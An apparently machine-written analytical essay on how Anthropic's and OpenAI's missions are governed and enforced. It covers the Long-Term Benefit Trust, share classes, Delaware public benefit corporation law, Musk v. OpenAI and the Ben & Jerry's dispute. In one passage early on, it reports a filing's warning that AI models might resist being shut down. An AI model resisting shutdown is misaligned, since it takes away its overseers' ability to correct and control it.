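Anthropic warned that its purpose could cost stockholders money. It said it might delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes another passage, which refers to decisions that may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". By including long-term interests, Anthropic has reserved the right to make decisions that never pay off financially, which goes beyond an ordinary board's usual defense that such spending pays off eventually.

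This warning helps protect the directors, because investors who read it before buying shares will find it hard to claim that a costly safety decision surprised them. But it only allows such decisions without committing Anthropic to make them, and it would be just as accurate if Anthropic never gave up a dollar for safety.

Anthropic also warned that it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve the Company Purpose or that the expected benefits will follow. That disclaimer is unsurprising, since no honest company could guarantee a benefit to humanity, but the accompanying list of risks is stranger. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports warnings that AI could pose existential risks to humanity, that models might resist being shut down, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them. Anthropic added that the entire insurance industry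 might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. David Hsu of the Wharton School thought Anthropic's case was different because the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that its capabilities could outpace safety. He called that "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

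Readers of the filing disagree about how candid it was. The L.A. Times columnist considered the effort to warn investors remarkable. thezvi thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. He also pointed out that, in its business plan, Anthropic expects to use its models to build better ones and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The plan also says that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did the same. These passages suggest that Anthropic sees little room for a costly delay of its own, though they don't contradict the warning about lost profits.

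### The trust and its members

Whether directors use that room depends partly on who chooses them. According to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors, can remove them, and advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks and effects on society. It doesn't run the company or set its strategy.

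Anthropic chose the original five trustees. The trustees now choose new members in consultation with the company and hold no financial stake in it, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. In its 2023 description of the trust, Anthropic said trustees serve one-year terms. Terms are evidently renewable, because two of the original trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, stayed until January 2026. Short terms let the trust replace an ineffective member quickly, but a trustee who antagonizes the others can also lose the seat within a year.

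The trust's power over the board grew in stages, from one seat to a majority. In 2023 Anthropic tied these stages to the passage of time and the amount of money raised. Ewan Kingston, a philosopher who teaches business ethics, gives September 2027 as the deadline for the majority. The trust elected Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and later Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

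Kingston first counted only three directors appointed by the trust, assuming Anthropic's earlier announcements were complete. A possible fourth, the former White House official Chris Liddell, had joined in February, but the announcement hadn't said that the trust appointed him. Kingston later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, as a trust appointee. If so, a founder held one of the four seats that give the trust its majority, and the trust's other appointees held only three of the board's seven seats. Kreps then resigned in May. The trust's majority is based on authorized seats, so a vacancy can leave it without a majority of the directors in office.

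The trust has also had vacancies. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had become a trustee. He later stepped down to join the company. His career does not suggest that he wanted the job while he was a trustee, or that it affected his judgment. But the move exposes a gap in the trustees' independence. A rule against holding shares doesn't stop a trustee from hoping for a well-paid job at the company, which would be a reason to stay on good terms with its executives.

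On October 21 the trust appointed Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist and former dean of science at Harvard. That gave it four members and left one seat empty, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The others were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
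- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who joined in July 2026

None of the four made his career in AI safety research. The original trustees included Paul Christiano, who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Both had worked on AI risk for years and left within a year of the trust's launch. Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trust could cover foreign policy and economic disruption well but was weaker on the risk of people losing control of AI. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed a book arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. To thezvi, the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

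Anthropic has defended these choices by saying that AI's effects are much wider than its technical risks. When Cuéllar joined, Shah said that the trust needed leaders who understood geopolitical competition, economic change and the balance of power between nations. Anthropic gave a similar reason for Fontaine's appointment. Also, the trustees' main job is to pick directors, which takes judgment of people more than knowledge of machine learning, and they can consult specialists. This defense would be stronger if the directors they picked were specialists. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan has long, relevant experience of deciding whether a potentially dangerous product is safe enough to sell. But if executives assure the committee that a model's behavior in testing is nothing to worry about, neither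 its members nor the trustees have the background to check the claim themselves.

### The share classes after the listing

Anthropic sold shares for $83 each in the November listing. That price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion if every option and similar right became a share, according to The Tech Portal. The company's five classes of stock separate voting rights from the right to profits.

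| Class | Holder | Votes | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
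| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and a public benefit fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

The Class F share doesn't carry a fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that its weight adjusts so that it always makes up 50.1% of the total. If all the Class A shares carry A votes, the number of votes on the Class F share is:

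F = A × 50.1 / 49.9 ≈ 1.004 × A

If Anthropic sold another billion Class A shares, the Class F share would gain slightly more than a billion votes. Founders usually lose control as a company issues stock to pay for its growth, but Anthropic's founders will keep it even if the company has to sell a great deal of stock to cover its computing commitments.

Amodei cannot cast the Class F vote alone. Each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, and any four can decide most questions, although some decisions need more. If the founders can't produce a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among the Class A votes. Public shareholders can decide an ordinary vote only in that case. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are divided three against three, and Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a proposal. The Class F votes would split the same way, and the proposal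 would pass.

The founders also own Class A shares, which they may vote as they like. After the listing, each held about 1.6% of the company's total voting power through these shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted together, they would have roughly 61% of the ordinary votes.

Class F begins to expire when fewer than three qualifying founders remain. The L.A. Times, using the October filing, reported that it ends about three years later, while Libnanews describes a 90-day wait followed by a 450-day one, or about a year and a half in total. Anthropic may have changed the terms before the final version.

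Class E gives employees votes on certain special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi, and it expires when Class F does. Employees won't personally profit from shares they have pledged, so Anthropic has given the most say to staff with the least money at stake relative to what they were granted. These employees still have some financial motive, since they may want their charities to receive as much as possible and most will have kept some shares.

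### Electing directors

The trust alone fills four of the seven board seats and can remove those directors, and neither the founders nor public shareholders can outvote it. Shareholders fill the other three seats by ordinary vote, which the founders control if at least four of them agree. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A buyers cannot decide the election of a director "regardless of how they vote".

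The trust cannot itself dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but boards can normally dismiss chief executives, so four directors could do it if they agreed with the trustees. If they refused, the trustees could replace them and try again. The founders could still keep Amodei on the board by electing him to one of the other three seats.

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. At the time, the trust had not yet elected anyone to the board. His answer no longer holds, because the trust can now elect a majority of the board, and those directors have the legal means to fire the chief executive. Without that power, the trust could not restrain the founders to protect the mission.

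The founders also have some influence over who joins the board. Because the trust can elect a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having a fully independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on that committee, KSL reports. The trustees can still elect whomever they like, but the committee may help decide which candidates they consider.

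### Amending the purpose

If the founders wanted to delete "responsibly" from the certificate, Delaware's default rules would require the board to approve the amendment first, and then holders of a majority of the voting power to vote for it. A certificate can set a higher requirement. The Class F share's 50.1% would satisfy the default stockholder requirement, though Founder LLC might need more than four founders to agree to such a basic change.

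The founders would find it harder to get the amendment through the board. They can elect only three directors, one short of a majority, so at least one of the trust's four would have to vote with them. The trustees could prevent this by electing directors who would refuse and by removing any who wavered. If Daniela Amodei holds one of the trust's seats and sided with the other founders, they would already have the fourth vote, and the trustees would have to remove her in time to stop the amendment.

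The founders could also block an amendment that the trust's directors wanted, such as one that defined "responsibly" by requiring an outside evaluation before each release. Public shareholders could not force or prevent a change. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote when an amendment harms that class's rights, but a new statement of purpose would not normally harm those rights.

Anthropic's trust appears to have less direct protection against a change to the company's mission than the OpenAI Foundation, which must approve in writing any change to OpenAI Group's mission. Anthropic's 2023 description gave the trust a right to advance notice of actions that would significantly alter the company, which is weaker than a veto. The trust's influence comes mainly from its power over the directors. The listing has added a different protection, because a public company must promptly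 disclose a change to its certificate. Anthropic could therefore no longer rewrite its purpose clause without many people noticing, as OpenAI's nonprofit could.

But the founders would have little reason to attempt an amendment, because the directors can change what "responsibly" means in practice by deciding what to release. Stockholders don't vote on those decisions. Voting thresholds protect the wording of a purpose, so they protect less when that wording is vague.

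### Overriding the trust

Anthropic has always regarded the trust as an experiment that might go wrong. In 2023 it described a failsafe that would let a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. According to thezvi, the arrangement after the listing lets the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Libnanews mentions that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment, but doesn't list them.

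The people who can force an override are therefore the ones the trust is supposed to oversee. The founders can block an override by withholding their support, and employees can block one if the founders need their votes, which makes employees the trust's main protection. The trustees cannot block one unless it also needs the approval of the directors they elect.

According to the L.A. Times, one of the murkier aspects of the design is what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and tried to use their board majority. In one possible sequence, the trust's four directors vote to dismiss Amodei, and the founders object and ask the staff to help them overrule the trust. Employees then have to choose between executives they know and trustees they have probably never met, while the value of their shares falls.

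OpenAI's crisis suggests how such a choice might go. If its employees had voted the way they signed the letter against the board, the directors would have lost even under a 90% requirement. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave too, and they also have formal votes. Class E is weighted toward people who have pledged shares to charity, which makes a different result more likely, but loyalty to the founders and sincere doubts about the trustees would still influence those people.

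Even so, the override has a reasonable purpose. Trustees choose their own successors, and no voter can remove them if they become careless or if a government or another company gains influence over them. KSL reports that Anthropic's stated aim was to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The prospectus also covers the possibility that the Class T share ends up with someone who doesn't share the mission. In that case, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose.

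The trust will become stronger if it outlasts Class F. Class A holders would then elect the other three directors, and the board would divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile majority of stockholders could not replace all three at once. The trust would keep its four seats, and Class E, the employees' formal means of helping to overrule the trust, would no longer exist. But several founders would have to leave first, and thezvi doubts they will do so before the period in which Anthropic expects AI to change the world most.

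### Protection from public shareholders

The design works best against the hostile buyer in Hart and Zingales's model, who needs more than half of the votes. Someone who bought every Class A share in Anthropic, including the founders' own, would have 49.9% of the ordinary votes and no say over the trust's four directors. Shareholders who sell without considering the mission therefore cannot hand over control. Anthropic warned investors that the structure could impede an unwanted merger, a bid for its shares or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

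Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest partners, each hold a stake worth more than $100 billion, but their Class N stock gives them no ordinary votes. With ordinary voting shares, they would have been obvious candidates to organize opposition to the founders. They remain superstakeholders, though, because they also supply Anthropic's computing power.

Public shareholders also have influence that no voting rule can remove. If they sell and the price falls, Anthropic has to issue more shares to raise the same amount of money, and its stock becomes less attractive to recruits. Some employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and most other holders must wait up to 180 days, so staff will increasingly be able to judge each decision by its immediate effect on the share price.

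Shielding managers from stockholders also assumes that managers care more than stockholders about the company acting responsibly, but sometimes stockholders care more. Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the same subject, The Straits Times reports. If pension funds believed that Anthropic was taking reckless risks, the Class F share would defeat their proposals just as it would a corporate raider's.

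### Reliance on the founders

Outsiders can't force the founders to act differently on most questions, so much depends on what the founders want. Anthropic described them to investors as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have acted together on their concerns before, when they left OpenAI as a group. Dividing the Class F vote among seven people is also safer than giving it to one.

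The founders also have large financial interests in the company. Amodei kept about 237 million shares and share rights after the listing, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price before the cost of exercising his options. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. If Amodei's pledge covered 80% of that holding, the rest would be worth about $4 billion, and a 10% rise in the share price would add about $400 million to it. The founders are therefore superstakeholders themselves, and the Class F share also gives them formal control of ordinary votes.

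Google is a discouraging precedent. Its founders also kept voting control when it listed in 2004, and its motto was "Don't be evil". Within eight years the company had settled two federal privacy cases, without admitting wrongdoing, and paid a record civil penalty of $22.5 million in one of them. The L.A. Times columnist observed that writing worthy intentions into a document doesn't make them permanent. The comparison is imperfect, because Google had no equivalent of the trust and its motto was not a legal purpose. But it shows that founder control protects a company from its investors without necessarily protecting its principles from the founders' own commercial plans.

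Some of the sharpest criticism of the structure has come from effective altruists, whose movement aims to do good as efficiently as possible and shares many members and concerns with Anthropic. Before the prospectus appeared, they argued that the trust was too removed from daily operations to affect them, that Hastings had no visible record of concern about catastrophic risk, and that private agreements with investors might prevent the trust's directors from dismissing the chief executive. They also pointed out that a company in constant need of capital will try to please investors, whatever its certificate requires. In a message to staff that leaked in 2025, Amodei conceded that the prospect of future investment could give funders "soft power".

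The listing has weakened the objection about private agreements, because investors' special rights normally end when a company goes public and because the prospectus describes who can elect and remove directors. The objections about the trust's distance, its choice of directors, and capital still apply, although Anthropic now has far more capital.

Oliver Hart, who co-developed the theory of amoral drift, joined Anthropic's critics just before the listing by signing a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The signatories accused Anthropic of retreating from earlier commitments. That charge concerns the company's conduct, not the design of its trust, but it is still awkward for defenders of the structure because a company protected from hostile buyers can still drift.

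Amodei has answered similar criticism, though not from these critics. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, he listed decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including delaying its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, aggressively filtering out dangerous biological requests and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that in several cases other considerations had left the company little choice. The list is reasonable evidence that the founders will sometimes give up money for the mission. It is much weaker evidence about the trust, because the founders made these decisions willingly, which doesn't show whether the trustees would have insisted if the founders had refused.

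## Who can hold a company to its mission

A company's mission needs outside enforcement only if its founders stop being willing to give up money for it. Someone else must then have standing, which is the legal right to sue, and a fair chance of winning. Standing depends mainly on the company's legal form, while the chance of winning depends more on the mission's wording, because a judge has to be able to work out what the mission required.

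### Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter governs both OpenAI Group and Anthropic. Section 362 requires a public benefit corporation to name one or more "specific public benefits" in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on at least one category of people, communities or interests, not counting stockholders as such. The subchapter has no test for "specific". Cleaner water in one county would count, and in practice a benefit to all of humanity does too.

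Section 365 requires directors to balance that benefit against other interests, but it makes a breach very hard to prove. Directors meet this duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A plaintiff therefore has to show that the directors were uninformed, had a conflict of interest or made a decision that was close to irrational.

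When a company's mission is vague, it is almost impossible to show that a decision was irrational. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* observes that the widespread commitment to developing AI in the public interest hides disagreement about what this requires. As long as sensible people disagree about what benefits humanity, a sensible person could approve nearly any release.

Proving a conflict of interest is also difficult. Under section 365, a director's ownership of company stock does not by itself create a conflict in these balancing decisions, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. Dario Amodei's stake of nearly $20 billion in Anthropic, for example, would not on its own disqualify him from weighing profit against safety.

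Even if a plaintiff won, the directors might not have to pay damages. Delaware allows a company to excuse its directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365, a director's failure to balance the required interests is not disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise. A company could therefore expose its directors to damages for such a failure by adding a clause to its certificate.

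The public has no standing under these rules, since directors owe no duty to the people the named benefit is supposed to help. People can still sue over an injury, and OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for contributing to self-harm and violence, according to Fortune (2026). But those plaintiffs have to prove that the product caused the harm, and the company's mission is largely irrelevant to their claims.

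That leaves the stockholders, but section 367 bars most of them from suing. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they can instead qualify with $2 million worth of shares, if that is less. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth about $25 billion, so only the Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other investors could sue alone. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a plaintiff can reach the $2 million threshold with about 24,100 shares. Anthropic's listing therefore gave many more people the right to sue over its mission, although most of them presumably bought the stock to make money.

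Stockholders also receive a report on the public benefit at least once every two years. Under section 366, it must contain the board's objectives for promoting the benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. OpenAI Group became a PBC in October 2025, so its first report should be due by October 2027. The company doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless its certificate or bylaws require it. The board also chooses its own standards, and if the mission is vague, it can choose easy ones. If it set a demanding standard and missed it, a plaintiff would at least have some evidence.

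*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports very little litigation over corporate purpose, which these weaknesses may explain. The chapter adds that some scholars consider the PBC form nearly redundant, because courts already defer to ordinary directors who take the public into account. *AI Governance*, a post by the investment firm Variant, points out that stockholders can normally abandon PBC status by a simple majority. The extra protections at OpenAI and Anthropic come from the Foundation, the trust and the special share classes, which the statute doesn't require.

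### Charities and the attorney general

A nonprofit has no stockholders, and typically only its directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. Directors in the minority are in a weak position if their colleagues can vote them off the board, as they can at OpenAI's nonprofit. The attorney general acts for the public because a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous and scattered to act for themselves. In California, the attorney general can also authorize a private person to sue in the state's name.

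Employees, users and most donors have no right to sue over a company's mission, so the opponents of OpenAI's restructuring, who included lawyers and former employees, wrote an open letter to two officials. The letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, not to build AGI.

Neither attorney general asked a court to decide whether that was right. They used their power to object as leverage and obtained 20 concessions, by Not For Private Gain's count, including the rule that puts the mission first in safety decisions. The campaign still thought the restructuring went against the charitable mission, but considered the result much better than OpenAI's first proposal.

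When a mission is vague, an attorney general can bargain for concrete terms, such as notice periods and board seats, that a judge might never find in the words "benefits all of humanity". But the public has to rely on the attorney general's judgment and interest. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are elected politicians with many other charities to supervise, and outsiders normally cannot force them to act. No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general has a comparable role there.

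### Who can sue the trustees

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue its trustees, so its creator has to give someone else that power, or a court will appoint an enforcer. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Anthropic's legal advisers said its trust agreement allows suits by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

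This arrangement works better against overzealous trustees than against lax ones. If the trustees remove every director who votes for a profitable release, stockholders lose money and have a reason to sue. If the trustees instead approve of everything the executives do, the stock may rise, and stockholders with standing would have little reason to sue. The chapter makes this point about stockholders, but it also applies to the company. A majority of Anthropic's directors owe their seats to the trustees, and a board that had itself put profit first would be unlikely to sue the trustees for allowing it.

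One possible exception is a charitable foundation or pension fund with stakes in many industries, which might sue lax trustees because a catastrophe at one AI company would damage its other holdings. But it would need a large enough stake and would have to sue before the catastrophe. It would also have to show that the trustees had misjudged what serves humanity's long-term benefit, which is as hard to prove against trustees as against directors.

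### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose as a donor. He gave about $38 million in its early years, and in 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, he argued that the defendants had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, that he had given his money for charitable purposes, and that they had breached that trust and enriched themselves at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, unwind OpenAI's restructuring and order the payment of more than $130 billion to its nonprofit.

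A promise to remain a nonprofit is much more specific than a promise to benefit humanity, but Musk had trouble showing that anyone had made it in binding form. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* reports that OpenAI's lawyers denied there was such an agreement. They also argued that his donations came without that condition, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit arm to compete with Google. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring before trial. She thought it debatable whether the emails and social media posts Musk relied on amounted to an enforceable contract or charitable trust.

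The trial didn't settle that question. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of evidence, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cutoff dates for his claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. Musk said he hadn't understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury found that he knew of the conduct he was suing over as early as 2021.

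Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In July 2026, press coverage still described this appeal as a plan. (His company xAI had by then appealed to the same court in a separate case against OpenAI, about trade secrets.)

The time limit is a particular problem in lawsuits over gradual drift. OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, took more money from Microsoft over the following years and restructured in 2025. A donor who had sued in 2019 would have been told that the nonprofit was still in charge and that the new arm served the mission. By 2024 it was too late to sue over the early steps. An exact promise makes it easier to date a breach. If OpenAI had promised in writing never to give investors a share of its profits, Musk would have known in 2019 that the promise was broken and had a clear deadline for suing.

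Two law professors testified at the trial that they saw nothing wrong with the for-profit entity, partly because of the value it had created for the nonprofit. That is a good answer to Musk's accusation that the defendants had stolen a charity, since the charity is now far richer. It doesn't answer the charge of drift, because a charity can grow rich while neglecting its purpose.

### A release over the safety staff's objection

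Suppose a board must decide whether to release the model with an unknown weapons risk, and the safety staff object in writing that they have not finished testing it. The directors read the objection, question both sides for an afternoon and approve the release.

The exact rule in the last column is the one suggested earlier, which bars the company from releasing a model until an outside evaluator finds that it does not pose a listed danger. The rule would be in a company's certificate of incorporation, or in a trust's agreement as an instruction to remove directors who broke it.

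| Legal form | Who could sue | Likely result under a vague mission | Would an exact rule change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | Directors win | Probably |
| Private PBC | Stockholders with 2% of the shares | Directors win | Probably, if a stockholder is willing to sue |
| Listed PBC | Stockholders with 2% or $2 million in shares, whichever is less | Directors win | Probably |
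| Nonprofit | Attorney general or a dissenting director | Directors probably win | Probably |
| Purpose trust that elects the directors | The company or large, long-term stockholders, against the trustees | Nobody sues | Probably not |

Under the vague mission, the directors are in a strong position in court because they informed themselves, heard the objection, and made a decision that some reasonable people would have agreed with. A court will not remake the decision to see whether it would have chosen differently.

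An exact rule would leave the directors nothing to balance. The only question would be whether they had the evaluator's finding, and a board may not knowingly break its own certificate. The rule might also let more stockholders sue. Section 367 applies its 2% threshold only to suits that enforce the balancing duty, so a smaller stockholder could argue that the threshold doesn't cover a suit over an outright ban. An ordinary corporation could adopt the same ban, so in this example the ban's wording matters more than PBC status.

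The directors might still look for a friendly evaluator. The dispute would then be about whether the evaluator was independent, which a court is better equipped to decide than what is good for humanity. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose*, published by Tech Policy Press, urged OpenAI to define in its PBC certificate what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. Under OpenAI's existing safety rule, a plaintiff would have to prove that the directors had stockholders in mind, but careful minutes would record only reasons connected with the mission.

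Changing the wording of the trust agreement would not help much. Even if it required the trustees to remove a director who had broken the release rule, the people with the right to sue if the trustees failed to do so would be profiting from the release.

The safety staff couldn't sue as employees to enforce the mission under any of these forms. At Anthropic, though, some might own $2 million in stock, enough to sue as stockholders. At OpenAI, they could take their concerns to California's attorney general, who can go to court over the 2025 memorandum.

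Anyone who sued would also be short of time. Musk's case took about two years to reach a verdict, while millions of people could be using a new model within days of its release. To stop a release, a plaintiff would need an early court order, and judges normally grant one only if the plaintiff shows they are likely to win. Few plaintiffs could show that if the company's mission were vague.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

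All of this assumes that the danger is a board that puts profit first. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) worry instead that people with the power to put a mission first may do too much. They call such people "self-appointed mission guardians" and use the ice cream company Ben & Jerry’s as their main example.

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and made it known for progressive causes. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought it in 2000, the two sides agreed on an unusual division of power. Unilever took charge of operations and finances, while a separate Ben & Jerry's board would protect the company's "social mission" and "brand integrity". Independent directors who chose their own successors controlled that board and could override Unilever, the sole owner, on those two matters.

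For about two decades, Ben & Jerry's independent board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The dispute was about sales in territories under Israeli control, according to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026). Several US states sold their Unilever securities, consumers organized counterboycotts, and an activist investor intervened. The independent directors and Unilever fought each other in court. During the dispute, Unilever's chief executive resigned and the company's market value fell by billions of dollars, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

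The directors did not get what they wanted either. In 2022, before the license was due to expire, Unilever gave the Israeli licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had called such sales inconsistent with the mission, and Unilever acted in response to their announcement. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which ended its exposure to the board's decisions.

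### Power without accountability

Fried and Reiter build a general argument on this case:

1. A mission to benefit society is open-ended, so a company cannot design incentives that lead its guardians to pursue it well.
2. Guardians who choose themselves and their successors answer to nobody, and investors cannot replace them.
3. They may therefore do too little, by giving in to commercial pressure, or too much.
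4. If they do too much, they can hurt investors and also set back the mission as they themselves understand it, an outcome that Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".
5. This happened at Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI, the only two companies whose investors had no way to remove such guardians.

They conclude that these guardians are a risk to investors and can be "worse than useless" to the mission, and they predict that few companies will choose such an arrangement again. In their account of OpenAI's 2023 crisis, the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fortune reports that Fried has argued that OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation did not solve the underlying problem.

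The "social mission" of Ben & Jerry's was vague enough that its directors could treat a conflict in the Middle East as part of it, and no text plainly showed they were wrong. A narrower mission, such as one limited to ingredients, wages and the environment, would have given Unilever a much better case for ignoring them, but it would also have kept the board out of causes that the founders might have wanted it to take up.

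But two cases are few, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians may work well elsewhere, as they did at Ben & Jerry's for two decades. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The size of the harm to investors is uncertain too. Unilever had other troubles at the time, including an unpopular bid for GlaxoSmithKline's consumer health business in early 2022, so the boycott explains only part of the fall in its value.

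*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) instead blames Ben & Jerry's troubles on its parent company, arguing that a two-tier structure exposes a subsidiary's mission to an unchecked parent with different motives. Unilever could defeat the board because it had kept control of operations. On this reading, the board had too little power, and a stronger one would have stopped the sales. That explains why the board couldn't protect the mission, but the directors were still at fault for starting a fight without seeing that Unilever could win.

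The evidence from OpenAI is weaker. If the WilmerHale review was right that the board fired Altman over trust, not safety, the directors were not sacrificing investors for a vague mission, as the argument requires. The mission also may not have suffered when safety-minded researchers left, since a rival with a stronger focus on safety could also help achieve it. Fried and Reiter make a stronger case that the directors lost influence over the company they were trying to steer.

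Their account of accountability is also narrow. They count guardians as accountable to investors only if investors can replace them, and they argue that guardians' legal duties do not stop them from putting the mission before profit. But the arrangement is meant to let guardians put the mission first. The OpenAI Foundation's directors answer to two attorneys general, though mainly for failing to serve the charity's purpose, and an attorney general would struggle to show that the directors had pursued a vague purpose too hard.

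*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* draws nearly the opposite lesson from OpenAI's crisis, which is that mission directors are too weak to resist employees and suppliers. The two views are more compatible than they seem, because a board that answers to nobody has little reason to explain itself or build support, and so may be unable to carry out its decisions. The remedies differ, though. Directors who are too weak need more power over pay and computing contracts, whereas someone must be able to remove directors who are likely to overreach.

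Fried and Reiter think Anthropic avoided trouble partly because it has a failsafe against the trustees, which they call a "kill switch". They accept that the switch also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. They wrote in May 2026, before the listing gave the founders and employees joint control of the switch. Outside investors cannot use it on their own, so it protects them less than the paper suggests.

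Fried and Reiter also advise regulators not to count on companies installing guardians voluntarily. They argue that a few companies with guardians would do society little good, because competitors without guardians would take the profitable opportunities those companies gave up. ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), an essay about Musk's lawsuit, similarly expresses little doubt that government must play a crucial role in making the most powerful models safe.

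### Shareholder activism and securities law

Maroussia Lévesque (2026) looks for ways to enforce the missions that companies already have. *Coming Soon* announces her November report for the AI Now Institute, a research organization. In it, she expects stock market listings to weaken AI companies' incentives to put the mission first, but also to give civil society new tools, including shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies. Both tools apply to Anthropic and Alphabet, but they will largely not apply to OpenAI until it lists its shares.

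Activists who own stock in a listed company can question its executives at annual meetings and put proposals to a vote. Anthropic's founders can defeat any proposal if they vote together, so activists there would have to rely on publicity and on persuading large investors. A specific request is harder to dismiss than a call to honor the mission. For example, activists could ask Anthropic to publish its public benefit report every year and measure its progress against an outside standard. Section 366 allows a company to require both of itself.

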